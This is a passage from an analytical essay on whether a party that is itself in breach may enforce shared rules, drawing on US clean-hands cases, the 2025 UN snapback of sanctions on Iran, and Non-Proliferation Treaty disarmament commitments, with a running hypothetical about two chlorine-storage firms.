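In *Kiefer-Stewart v. Seagram* (1951), an Indiana liquor wholesaler accused two distillers of agreeing to sell only to wholesalers who kept to the distillers' maximum prices. The distillers answered that the wholesaler had joined other wholesalers in fixing minimum prices. The Supreme Court held that this was no defence, because the government or anyone the wholesaler had injured could take separate action against the wholesaler. This case is the closest of these to Alder and Brook, because both sides were accused of the same kind of breach.

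In *Perma Life Mufflers v. International Parts* (1968), the claimants sued over a scheme they had joined. They ran Midas muffler shops under contracts that required them to buy from Midas, charge its prices and stay within their own territories. They had signed willingly, and some had asked for more shops. The lower courts dismissed most of their claims, holding that they were equally at fault, but the Supreme Court let them sue. Justice Black accepted that a claimant who collects triple damages may be as blameworthy as the defendant, but he thought the threat of private suits was too useful a deterrent to give up. He also noted that the dealers had accepted the restrictions to get a business opportunity. Their gains from the scheme could still reduce their damages.

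The decision left some room for the defence. Black did not decide what should happen to a claimant who had helped to design the scheme, and several of his colleagues would have barred one who was as responsible as the defendant. In *Bateman Eichler v. Berner* (1985), a case about investors who had bought shares on false inside tips, the Court set two conditions for turning away such a claimant:

1. He must be at least about as responsible as the defendant for the breach he is suing over.
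2. Turning him away must not seriously weaken enforcement of the law or protection of the public.

In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to discrimination at work. Christine McKennon lost her job at a newspaper at 62 and sued for age discrimination. While questioning her, the newspaper's lawyers learned that she had copied confidential financial papers and taken them home to protect herself in case the company tried to get rid of her. The newspaper said it would have fired her for this had it known, and the lower courts ruled against her.

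The Supreme Court unanimously revived her case. It reasoned that Congress had passed the law to deter discrimination as well as to compensate its victims, so an employer that discriminates should not escape liability because it later finds a better reason for the dismissal. But if the newspaper could prove that it would have dismissed her for the copying alone, she would generally not get her job back, and she could normally claim lost wages only up to the day it found out about the copying.

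These cases matter for the part of Musk's lawsuit that is still pending. He and xAI accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of restricting competition, partly by discouraging OpenAI's investors from funding its rivals. In June the judge expressed doubts about these claims, given the fierce competition in AI. But if the claims have merit, *Perma Life* would make it hard for OpenAI to defeat them by pointing to Musk's conduct.

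### Who loses if the claimant is turned away?

The cases suggest that a claimant's own misconduct in the same matter is a good reason to refuse a remedy that mainly benefits him. They also suggest that a court should grant a remedy that mainly protects the public and deal with the claimant's misconduct in some other way.

Triple damages are an awkward fit because few remedies benefit a claimant more. But the law offers that money to get people to sue, so a better test than who receives it is who would be worse off if the court dismissed the case. Dismissing *Keystone* mainly hurt Keystone, while dismissing *Perma Life* would have hurt both the claimants and every customer who might have paid less for a muffler.

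Protecting the public can also be a reason to refuse a claim. G.S. Suppiger leased its patented salt-tablet machines on condition that customers buy its unpatented tablets, then sued a competitor, Morton Salt, for infringing the patent. In 1942 the U.S. Supreme Court refused to help Suppiger, because courts may withhold aid from someone who is using a right against the public interest. Winning the suit would have furthered Suppiger's attempt to monopolize the unpatented tablets.

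Musk's claim is harder to classify. A charitable trust exists for the public, so the public loses if a court refuses to enforce it because one donor behaved badly. But Musk was asking for $134 billion from a competitor. Whether that award would mostly serve the trust's purpose or Musk himself depends on whether the court orders the money returned to the charity or paid to him. The public also does not depend on Musk alone, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware can enforce a charity's obligations.

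Now suppose that Alder reports Brook for the valve that both firms lack. If Alder wants the inspector to make Brook fit one, the residents gain, and Alder's record is no reason to ignore the report. But if Alder wants Brook to compensate it for sales lost while Brook was saving £300,000, a court could reasonably refuse, because the gain would be private and Alder saved the same amount by the same breach.

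An order closing Brook's plant until it has a valve falls in between. It would make one tank safe, but Brook's customers might well switch to Alder, which would then store more chlorine in a tank that is no safer. Closing both plants would protect the town better, but Alder would be less likely to ask for that.

*McKennon* suggests a way to use Alder's report without rewarding Alder. The inspector acts on the report, but Alder gets no share of the fine and no leniency for its own tank. This works even if Alder talked Brook into delaying the purchase. That would be a strong reason to deny Alder money, but the residents would still need protection.

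The firms most likely to notice a missing valve are the ones that know how the tanks work and what the valves cost. Under a strict clean-hands rule, only firms in full compliance could report it. If every firm in the industry were behind, each firm's breach would protect the others from complaints by competitors. The same would be true of AI developers that had all missed their own safety pledges.

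The analogy between these court cases and shared safety standards has limits. The judges in *Perma Life* and *McKennon* could cite laws in which Congress had decided that private suits serve the public, but a trade association's pledge may have no provision on who should enforce it. A court can also compel evidence from both sides and order either to pay. States that accuse one another of breaking a treaty often have no such court, and lawyers disagree about whether a clean-hands rule applies between states.

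Savitt complained that Musk used the law as a weapon, and a firm could use reports the same way. Alder could watch only its closest competitor and file its report the week before a big contract is awarded. Under *Kiefer-Stewart*, others can still take action against Alder, but that doesn't help Brook if nobody does. The association could promise to inspect the complainant's tank too whenever it receives a complaint. That would be fairer to Brook, but some firms would then not report a competitor's tank, to avoid an inspection of their own.

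## Restoring UN sanctions on Iran: parties in breach as enforcers

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The deal, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), was with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The UN Security Council endorsed it in Resolution 2231, which lifted the Council's earlier sanctions and gave the parties a way to restore them, known as "snapback".

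The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal, and failed. Britain, France and Germany (the "E3") used it in August 2025, while Iran accused them of breaking their own promises. Most Council members think the E3's move restored the sanctions, but Russia and China deny that it had any effect.

### How the sanctions return

Imposing UN sanctions normally takes nine of the Council's 15 votes, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. Snapback reverses this. UN News (2025) describes the procedure:

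1. A state that participates in the deal notifies the Council of significant non-performance by another participant.
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the relief in place.
3. If it does not adopt one, the old sanctions return automatically.

A permanent member of the Security Council that belongs to the deal can therefore make the complaint and then veto continued sanctions relief. Its own compliance record matters more because it holds both powers, as Alder's would if Alder could report Brook's missing valve and also cast the deciding vote on the panel.

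The deal has its own complaints procedure, which Sedehi (2026) describes in *UN Sanctions on Iran*. A complaint goes first to the Joint Commission, a committee of the participants, for 15 days. The foreign ministers then have 15 days, and an advisory board has another 15 to give a non-binding opinion. The Joint Commission considers that opinion for up to five days, and only then may a dissatisfied complainant go to the Security Council. The snapback paragraph of Resolution 2231 does not explicitly require a complainant to complete these stages first, although in it the Council says it intends to take into account any advisory board opinion.

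Snapback also had to happen before 18 October 2025, when Resolution 2231 was due to expire and the Council's old sanctions would otherwise have ended for good.

### A state that had left the deal

In May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would reimpose the sanctions it had lifted under the deal. Iran began to reduce its own compliance a year later. When the United States invoked snapback in 2020, most Council members, including the three Europeans, said it could not do so because it was no longer a participant in the deal. The United States declared the UN sanctions restored anyway, and most other governments ignored the declaration.

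The American argument was better than this reception suggests. In *Letter dated 21 August 2020*, Craft (2020) pointed out that Resolution 2231 lists the United States by name among the "JCPOA participants" and gives the right of notification to any "JCPOA participant State". The Council could have limited the right to states "currently" participating or in full compliance. It did exclude the European Union by adding the word "State", so it had evidently considered who should qualify. Craft also argued that a president's change of policy could not alter a Council resolution.

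Some critics also argued that a state that violates its legal obligations loses the corresponding rights. Craft replied that the deal was a political arrangement, so the United States had broken no legal obligation by abandoning it. She added that these critics were happy for Iran to keep benefiting from Resolution 2231, even though Iran had violated it by transferring arms.

Craft's case seems stronger against the objection about violations than against the objection about leaving. If only states with a perfect record could give notice, every notification would begin with a dispute about the notifying state's record. A state's departure is much easier to establish, especially when its president has announced it on television. A state that has left also has little claim under fair play, because it is asking others to keep to the restrictions of a scheme whose burdens it has stopped bearing.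 But no court ruled on the question, and Craft's reading of the text remains arguable.

### Three states that had stayed

On 28 August 2025 the three European foreign ministers sent the Council a notification, which Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward (2025) circulated as *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025*. The deal allowed Iran to hold 300 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent. By May 2025, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), it had 8,413 kg, of which 409 kg was enriched to 60 per cent. The ministers said the 409 kg was more than nine times the amount at which the possibility of making a bomb could not be ruled out. They also claimed to have "consistently upheld" their own commitments.

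On 19 September Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions relief in place, nine Security Council members voted against, and two abstained (UN Press, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same margin a week later (Stimson 2025, *UN Security Council rejects China-Russia resolution extending Iran nuclear sanctions relief*). States that accept the snapback hold that the old resolutions applied again from 28 September. Besides imposing sanctions, those resolutions prohibit Iran from enriching any uranium (Arms Control Association, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*).

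The proposal to continue sanctions relief received only four votes, so it would have failed even if nobody had a veto. Denmark, Greece and Slovenia, which voted against it, belong to the European Union, which Iran also accuses of breaking the deal. But Panama, Sierra Leone and Somalia voted against it too, and they had never promised Iran anything under the deal. This partly answers the worry that the Europeans were judging their own case. However, the vote did not decide whether the Europeans were entitled to complain, and several of the nine members that voted against the proposal mainly used their speeches to call for more diplomacy.

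In *Letter dated 18 October 2025*, Iran, Russia and China argued that the three European states "lack the standing" to invoke snapback because they had stopped performing their own commitments and had not exhausted the complaints procedure (Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy, 2025). Iran's foreign minister went further in *Letter from Seyed Abbas Araghchi Minister of Foreign Affairs*, arguing that a state remains a participant only while it complies in good faith, so the Europeans had ceased to be participants, much as the Americans had.

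That argument is too broad. By the same test, Iran would have ceased to be a participant when it exceeded the enrichment limits, unless it had a good excuse. Any accused state could also disqualify its accuser by alleging a lapse, and the Council would have to judge the accuser before it could hear the complaint.

### Had they followed the procedure?

The Europeans say they started the complaints procedure on 14 January 2020. Sedehi writes that the Joint Commission never convened on their complaint and that the later stages never took place. The letter that Beutin and colleagues circulated lists four meetings of the Commission in 2020, one at ministerial level. Writing for Russia in *Letter dated 11 August 2025*, Polyanskiy (2025) replies that the Commission never decided to activate the procedure, whose rules don't specify which days count towards the time limits.

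The Europeans are in an awkward position because they had earlier rejected Iran's reasons for cutting its compliance, saying that Iran had not exhausted the same procedure. Iran's position is awkward too, because in a letter published in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), it claims to have exhausted the procedure in 2018 on the basis of a written complaint and two meetings, one of them between ministers. Neither side mentions an opinion from the advisory board in its letter. If those steps were enough for Iran, it is hard to see why similar ones were not enough for the Europeans.

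Russia's version would also have let Iran or its allies stop any complaint by refusing to agree that the procedure had begun. That would have defeated the point of a clause designed to get around vetoes. Britain answered that Resolution 2231 requires only a notification.

### Does a party in breach lose its rights?

The argument that a party in breach has no standing to restore the sanctions relies on the International Court of Justice's 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia. The Court wrote that "a party which disowns or does not fulfil its own obligations" cannot keep the rights it claims to derive from the relationship.

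South Africa had governed Namibia under a League of Nations mandate, on behalf of the people who lived there. It refused to answer to the United Nations, and it kept governing after the General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966. The Court was explaining why South Africa could lose its power over the territory for such a breach. That reasoning does not establish that a state with lapses of its own may not report another state's. The principle would also weaken Iran's position, since Iran was claiming sanctions relief under a deal whose limits it had openly stopped observing.

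The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties has more exact rules, but they apply only to a "material" breach, which means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. If one party to a two-party treaty commits such a breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty. If there are more parties:

- the others may suspend or end it by unanimous agreement;
- a party that the breach especially affects may suspend it between itself and the violator;
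- any innocent party may suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes everyone's position.

The last rule suits arms control and fits Iran's case best, because Iran could not limit its enrichment for France's benefit while ignoring the limit towards the United States. But a right to suspend would only excuse Iran for exceeding the limits, and would not invalidate another state's notification.

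It is also doubtful that the deal was a treaty. Araghchi himself stressed that it was not. Polyanskiy argues that the Council made the deal binding by endorsing it and attaching it to Resolution 2231. Craft replies that the Council uses "decides" when it means to create obligations, and that the resolution only "endorses" the deal. Craft's reading is more natural. It implies that neither Iran nor the Europeans broke international law simply by failing to perform the deal, so the rules on treaty breach apply only by analogy. Sedehi thinks that good faith and reciprocity still matter, because the participants committed to both in the deal's preamble.

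The Court considered breaches by both sides in its 1997 *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* judgment. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary abandoned its part in 1989, citing environmental dangers. In May 1992 it declared the treaty over, and that October Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river into a canal on its own side. The Court held that both states had broken the treaty but that it was still in force. If breaches by both sides could end a treaty, a state could escape one by breaking it and provoking the other side to do the same.

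On this reasoning, the snapback clause remained in force despite the parties' failures to comply. But the Court also held that Hungary had damaged its right to end the treaty, because its breach had led to Czechoslovakia's. Iran could use this holding against any state whose breach had led to Iran's. The United States fits that description much better than France does.

In a case decided in 2011, Greece argued before the International Court of Justice that Macedonia's breaches of their agreement excused its own. Greece had promised not to oppose Macedonia's entry into international organisations under the provisional name "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia", but in 2008 it opposed Macedonia's invitation to join NATO. The Court found only one breach by Macedonia, an army unit's use of a banned symbol, which had ended in 2004, and Greece could not show that it had acted in response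 to this. The Court therefore did not decide whether international law has a general rule that excuses a state from performing when the other side has not performed. Unlike Greece, Iran can show that it was responding to the other side's conduct, since it complained about the American withdrawal at once and cited it when it began to reduce compliance.

### Countermeasures and clean hands

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, set out the conditions in 2001:

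1. The other state has committed an international wrong, and the measure is aimed at that state.
2. The injured state has asked it to comply, and has normally given notice and offered to negotiate.
3. The measure is temporary and, as far as possible, reversible.
4. It is proportionate to the injury.
5. It does not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.
6. The injured state still follows any dispute procedure that applies between the two.

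Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube failed on proportionality, because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river.

Countermeasures do not require clean hands. A state that has broken some of its own obligations may still take them, although other states may also take them against it. The order of events matters more, because a lawful countermeasure is not a wrong and its target may not answer it with another. Iran argues along these lines when it calls the European complaint of 2020 a "remedy for remedy". If Iran's enrichment was a lawful response to the American withdrawal, the Europeans had no grounds for complaint. But the limits on enrichment also protected the Europeans, who had not withdrawn.

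The Security Council may lawfully impose sanctions, and a state that gives notice to trigger snapback is using a power the Council gave it. Snapback therefore doesn't need to qualify as a countermeasure. If unclean hands deprived the Europeans of that power, the rule must come from outside the law of countermeasures.

In his *Sixth report on diplomatic protection*, Dugard (2004) found that states had often made the clean hands argument against each other at the International Court of Justice and that the Court had never upheld it. For example, Germany sued the United States for not telling two German prisoners, the LaGrand brothers, that they could contact their consulate. The United States answered that Germany itself only apologized in such cases. The Court held in 2001 that the evidence did not show this. When the United States made a similar argument against Mexico, the Court said that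 faults in Mexico's own practice would not block Mexico's claim.

Dugard thought the evidence for the doctrine was inconclusive and advised the Commission to leave it out of its rules on protecting nationals abroad. He thought that if it applied at all, it belonged in the main part of a case, where it might reduce or remove the other side's responsibility.

The Court's position has changed little since then. In *Certain Iranian Assets*, Iran sued the United States over laws that let victims of terrorism collect damages from Iranian property. The United States replied that Iran's support for terrorism gave it unclean hands. In 2019 the Court refused to find the case inadmissible on that ground but, as Sedehi notes, left the argument open as a defence on the merits. In 2023 it rejected that defence too, because the alleged wrongdoing was not connected closely enough to Iran's claims, and it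 again avoided deciding whether the doctrine exists.

The United States and Iran have both been inconsistent about the clean hands doctrine. The United States relied on it against Iran in court but dismissed a similar argument at the Security Council, while Iran opposed the doctrine in court and made the similar argument at the Council. If the doctrine exists and requires a close connection between the two sides' failures, Iran would easily meet that requirement against the Europeans, because those failures concern the same deal. Iran would still have to show that the Europeans had failed to meet an obligation.

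### What the Europeans failed to do

Iran makes two different kinds of complaint, one of which is about lost trade. After 2018 the United States threatened foreign companies that did business with Iran, and most European ones left. In July 2018 the remaining parties made 11 commitments meant to keep trade going, and Iran says the Europeans never meaningfully fulfilled any of them. The Europeans set up a payment channel, INSTEX, which Iran called symbolic in its letter to the EU.

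A government can promise to help companies trade, but it can't easily make a bank risk its American business to serve Iranian customers. If the Europeans promised their best efforts and made them, then American sanctions caused the lost trade and the Europeans did not breach their commitment. They would be like a firm that has no valve because the manufacturer has a long waiting list. Iran can fairly reply that they could have done more, for instance by compensating companies that traded or buying Iranian goods themselves. That would have been expensive and could have started a serious quarrel with Washington. Nobody has established whether the Europeans were unable to do more or unwilling to accept the expense and the risk of a quarrel.

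The other complaint concerns 18 October 2023, the deal's "Transition Day", when the European Union and Britain were due to lift more of their sanctions. A month earlier, they announced that they would not. Their reason was that Iran had by then been exceeding the deal's limits for four years. American pressure doesn't explain their refusal, because lifting a sanction requires only a decision by the government that imposed it.

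Whether that reason is good enough depends on paragraph 36 of the deal, which lets a participant stop performing its commitments if its complaint remains unresolved. Both sides need this provision, and Iran relies on it to defend its enrichment since 2019. If it protects Iran, it seems to protect the Europeans as well, unless Iran's conduct was so clearly justified that they had no complaint. If it does not protect Iran, Iran broke its commitments four years before Transition Day. Either way, the European decision is a weak reason to disqualify them.

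Iran may have been open to snapback even if it was entitled to stop performing. Resolution 2231 refers to "significant non-performance" and makes no exception for non-performance that is justified. On this reading, snapback mostly returns the parties to their positions before the deal, and the Europeans did not have to show that Iran was to blame.

The uneven burden is harder to defend. In a summary by Iran's Foreign Ministry (2026), the Iranian, Russian and Chinese ministers complain that snapback would "reward the US withdrawal". They have a point, since the United States left first, bore no comparable penalty, and got the sanctions it had failed to restore in 2020. In July 2025 the Europeans offered to postpone the deadline on terms that the German Federal Foreign Office called "fair and achievable", but one condition was that Iran resume direct talks with the United States, which had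 bombed Iranian nuclear sites the month before.

This is a complaint about fairness, and it doesn't make 409 kg of highly enriched uranium any less dangerous to Iran's neighbours. Their safety would justify sanctions that made Iran more likely to give up the uranium or let inspectors see it, but there is little sign so far that the restored sanctions have done so.

### Sanctions that two permanent members do not recognise

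In March 2026 the Security Council was still arguing about whether the UN sanctions on Iran were in force. Russia and China objected to holding a meeting on the sanctions, but the Council voted 11 to 2, with two abstentions, to hold it. Russia said that the Europeans and the United States had "stripped themselves of the right" to use snapback, according to UN Press' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*.

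The committee that should oversee the sanctions works by consensus, so Russia and China can block it. Arab News's *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* reported that by September 2026 the committee had not met since its return. On 17 September the two countries also vetoed a resolution to extend the mandate of its panel of experts, which still had no members. Eleven Council members voted for the resolution, according to Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). States that accept the snapback can still freeze Iranian assets and stop arms shipments themselves, but the Council has no working way to deal with states that don't.

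That same month, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the Council for breaching its duties to inspectors, which gave the Council a separate reason to act. Those duties do not come from the 2015 deal, so Iran can't answer the referral by pointing to Transition Day or INSTEX. But Russia and China can still veto new sanctions, and by then Iran and the United States were at war. Inspectors had been unable to check Iran's enriched uranium since Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025.

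One proposal is to set up a monitoring team outside the Security Council, as several governments did after Russia ended UN monitoring of the sanctions on North Korea in 2024. The team would include the United States, Britain, France and Germany, so four states that Iran accuses of breaking the nuclear deal would report on sanctions violations.

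## Nuclear and chemical disarmament: enforcers behind on their own promises

The five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can each veto sanctions on a state that tries to build nuclear weapons. All five have nuclear weapons and have promised to negotiate giving them up. Many other governments think they are far behind on that promise.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties, counts five of them as nuclear-weapon states because each had tested a weapon before 1967. The other parties promise never to acquire a nuclear weapon and to let the IAEA check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Article VI commits every party, including the five, to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on general and complete disarmament,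 which would cover other weapons too.

In this exchange, a non-nuclear state has to keep its promise from the day it joins, and inspectors can catch it if it doesn't, but the nuclear states' promise under Article VI has no deadline and no inspectors. It is as if Brook had to fit its valve as soon as it signed the pledge, while Alder only had to hold sincere talks about fitting one.

### The promises of 1995, 2000 and 2010

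The treaty originally ran for 25 years, but in May 1995 its parties agreed without a vote to make it permanent. *Is Past Prologue?* (Rauf, 2023) describes this extension as part of an "interlinked and indivisible" package that also contained new disarmament commitments. By accepting the package, the non-nuclear states gave up their best means of pressure, the threat to let the treaty lapse. The nuclear states' later failures to keep their commitments are harder to excuse because they had already received a permanent treaty in return.

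In 1998 seven states that wanted faster disarmament, including Brazil, Egypt, Ireland and South Africa, formed the New Agenda Coalition and began to define the steps they wanted, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The 2000 NPT review conference adopted 13 such steps, including an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear states to eliminate their arsenals. The 2010 conference repeated that undertaking in a 64-point plan, and the nuclear states agreed to reduce "all types of nuclear weapons, deployed and non-deployed" (*2010 NPT Review Conference 64-point Action Plan*, copy published by Australia's foreign ministry).

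| Promise | Year | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996, and its early entry into force | 1995, 2000 | States signed it in 1996, but it is still not in force. China, Egypt, Iran and the United States are among those that have not ratified it. |
| A treaty to stop making uranium and plutonium for weapons, within five years | 2000 | Negotiations had not begun by 2020. |
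| Preserving the treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences | 2000 | The United States withdrew in 2002. |
| Fewer short-range nuclear weapons | 2000 | The United States abandoned a treaty banning a whole class of missiles in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia followed. |
| Rapid cuts in the world's total stockpile | 2010 | The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, New START, expired in February 2026. |

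The nuclear states have disarmed further than this table suggests. Rauf notes that the United States and Russia have each cut their arsenals by more than 80 per cent from their Cold War peaks, and that France has destroyed its test site and its plants for making weapons material. But the nine nuclear-armed states still held 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90 per cent of them American or Russian, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

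The five have also tried to change what they promised. The steps agreed in 2000 did not make nuclear disarmament wait for general and complete disarmament. In a joint statement in 2015, the five linked the two again, which Rauf reads as making nuclear disarmament conditional on general disarmament. If so, they have promised very little, because they could keep their warheads until every country had given up its tanks.

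Some non-nuclear states are also behind on their promises. Egypt, a founding member of the New Agenda Coalition, will not ratify the test ban until Israel renounces nuclear weapons. In 1995 the parties also agreed to make new nuclear sales only to countries that accept inspection of all their nuclear activities, but the world's main suppliers, most of them non-nuclear states, made an exception for India in 2008. Even so, Acheson (2015), in *The NPT Action Plan Monitoring Report*, found that compliance on disarmament lagged far behind compliance on non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

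### New York, May 2026

The parties review the treaty roughly every five years and try to agree on a final document by consensus. They failed in 2015 and 2022, and failed again on 22 May 2026 after four weeks of talks in New York. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put his draft forward because he saw there was no consensus.

The main obstacle to consensus at the 2026 NPT Review Conference was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation insisted on keeping it (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026),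 Iran's representative called the nuclear states' refusal to disarm a "manifest violation" of their obligations, and the American representative called Iran "a prolific Treaty violator".

The drafts are more informative about Article VI than the speeches. They shrank from 13 pages to eight. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear states, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove passages that would have committed them to specific action. By the end, the text no longer mentioned the urgency of disarmament, a successor to New START or a policy of never using nuclear weapons first. It also omitted the principle that making the treaty permanent did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons permanently.

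The United States had also tried to remove support for the test ban from the draft, but most other states resisted and it stayed in. Russia, China and Iran blocked a last proposal to save only the part of the draft on improving future reviews, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

### Hart's principle of fair play

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* explains that those who enjoy the benefits of a scheme without accepting its restrictions free-ride on other people's sacrifices. Both the nuclear states and a state with a secret weapons programme might be free-riding in this sense, since both gain when other countries do without nuclear weapons.

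The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated the underlying principle in 1955. Tosi (2017), in *The Possibility of a Fair Play Account of Legitimacy*, quotes his formulation, which has these parts:

1. A number of people conduct a joint enterprise according to rules, and so restrict their liberty.
2. Some of them "have submitted to these restrictions when required".
3. Others have benefited from that submission.
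4. The people who submitted have a right to "a similar submission" from the people who benefited.

John Rawls set stricter conditions in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person must do his part under an institution's rules if the institution is reasonably just and he has voluntarily accepted its benefits or used the opportunities it offers. Rawls, too, says that those who have submitted to the rules have the right to demand this.

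The two versions differ over India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty. Under Rawls's version, these states owe nothing unless they have voluntarily accepted the treaty's benefits in some other way. Tosi writes that other philosophers think receiving an important enough good, such as national defence, creates a duty even for people who never asked for it. On that view, the three states might owe the rest of the world some restraint.

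The versions also differ if the treaty is unjust. Under Rawls's version, a badly unjust scheme creates no duties of fair play. If the treaty were that unjust, New Zealand would lose its fair-play claim against a state with a secret weapons programme as well as its claim against the United States. Non-nuclear states that denounce the treaty as unfair therefore have a reason not to exaggerate how unfair it is.

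On either wording, only a participant that has restricted itself gains the right to demand that others do the same. South Africa, which built a handful of nuclear weapons and then dismantled them, has about as strong a claim to that right as any state could have, while the United States would struggle to claim it.

An American diplomat might reply by pointing to the words "when required". The treaty forbids the nuclear states to give their weapons to anyone else, and they have largely complied. It doesn't require them to give up any warheads by a particular date, so perhaps they have submitted to everything required of them so far.

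But Article VI does require the five nuclear-weapon states to negotiate in good faith, and their excuses for not doing so are only partly convincing. At the conference, Russia and China regretted that the United States had not taken up chances to negotiate a successor to New START. The United States pointed out that it had proposed talks among several nuclear states, which China refused, saying that the country with the largest arsenal should not shift its responsibilities onto others. Each may have a fair point about the others, since no state can negotiate alone, but that does not explain why the five cooperated so effectively to delete commitments from the draft.

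### Who may enforce the treaty?

The nuclear states may still have a right to enforce the treaty even if they have no claim under fair play. Hart recognised other sources of rights, such as promises, and every party to the treaty made its promises to every other party.

Tosi distinguishes a claim right, which entitles its holder to someone else's compliance, from a power right, which is the ability to change what other people may or must do. Hart's principle clearly supports a claim right. Tosi argues that it can also support a power right, because the rules of a complicated scheme may give certain officials the power to make further rules, and participants in a fair scheme have a duty to obey those rules too. On this view, an official's power comes from the scheme, so it does not depend on whether he has made the sacrifices that others have.

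The non-nuclear states have the better claim to demand compliance, but the five nuclear states have more power to enforce it because the UN Charter gives them permanent seats and vetoes on the Security Council, which can impose binding sanctions. Similarly, Alder's director could cast a valid vote on the association's panel without having a claim of her own against Brook.

Non-nuclear states can do a good deal of enforcement without the Security Council. They hold most of the seats on the IAEA's board, which can find a state in breach of its duties to inspectors, and they can refuse to sell that state nuclear equipment. Enforcing Article VI against the nuclear states is much harder. The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested nuclear weapons, tried in 2014 by suing all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan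 went forward, because the other six had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction. In 2016 the Court dismissed all three because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued, so it did not decide whether anyone had broken a duty to negotiate. In the British case, the judges split eight to eight and the president cast the deciding vote.

"Non-nuclear" states also differ in how much they have given up. When Rauf wrote, the United States kept about 180 nuclear weapons in five NATO countries that have none of their own. West European governments defended such arrangements in New York as compatible with the letter of the treaty. That may be so, but a state that relies on an ally's bomb has given up less than Ireland has, so its claim under fair play is weaker than Ireland's, though still stronger than its ally's.

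### What the nuclear states can answer

The International Court of Justice advised unanimously in 1996 that states must pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament and bring them to a conclusion. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no deadline, so nuclear-weapon states can argue that nobody can show they are late. *The Meaning of Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* describes the nature and exact scope of the article's obligations as uncertain. That uncertainty would be a good reason for a court to hesitate before finding a breach, but states still have a duty to negotiate.

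Some of the later promises did have deadlines. The parties set a 1996 deadline for the test-ban treaty and met it, although the treaty is still not in force. They allowed five years from 2000 for the treaty on weapons material but did not start negotiating. Pakistan, which is outside the NPT, is partly to blame because for years it blocked talks in a forum that works by consensus. That gives the nuclear states a decent excuse for missing the deadline, but not for removing references to a production moratorium from the 2026 draft, since each of them could stop production without Pakistan's agreement.

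A better answer is that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons protects every state, whoever does the enforcing. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* states in its preamble that proliferation "would seriously enhance the danger of nuclear war". A new nuclear state would threaten its non-nuclear neighbours first, and they would gain nothing if France, embarrassed about its own warheads, declined to act.

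As with Alder's report on Brook, this supports only enforcement that makes people safer, and it also applies to the enforcer's own arsenal. The parties were concerned about the devastation of any nuclear war, including one started by countries that already have nuclear weapons.

The nuclear states can also argue that one unfair or neglected term does not cancel the others. Tosi supports them to some extent, because he thinks fair play justifies a scheme as a whole, so a participant can't reject a rule just because that rule looks unfair when taken alone. By that test, the treaty has a lot in its favour. Only one non-nuclear member, North Korea, has gone on to acquire nuclear weapons, and Rauf reports that the parties have largely carried out their commitments on inspections and peaceful uses. Non-nuclear states have gained security from one another's restraint, even though the five have not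 disarmed.

But the scheme as a whole still has to share its benefits and burdens fairly, and the nuclear states' commitment under Article VI is a large part of their contribution. A state can't refuse its own obligations over a minor grievance, but it has a much better case if the five nuclear states have never met theirs under Article VI. Even then, it should withdraw openly, as the treaty allows. A state that secretly builds a weapon while remaining a member goes on benefiting from restraint it no longer shows, so the five's failure on Article VI gives it no defence.

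### Does slow disarmament weaken enforcement?

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, told reporters after the conference that it was simply wrong for nuclear states to assume that others would keep their non-proliferation obligations while they neglected their own. She may be right that the assumption is unfair, but research is needed to determine whether other states would in fact keep their obligations.

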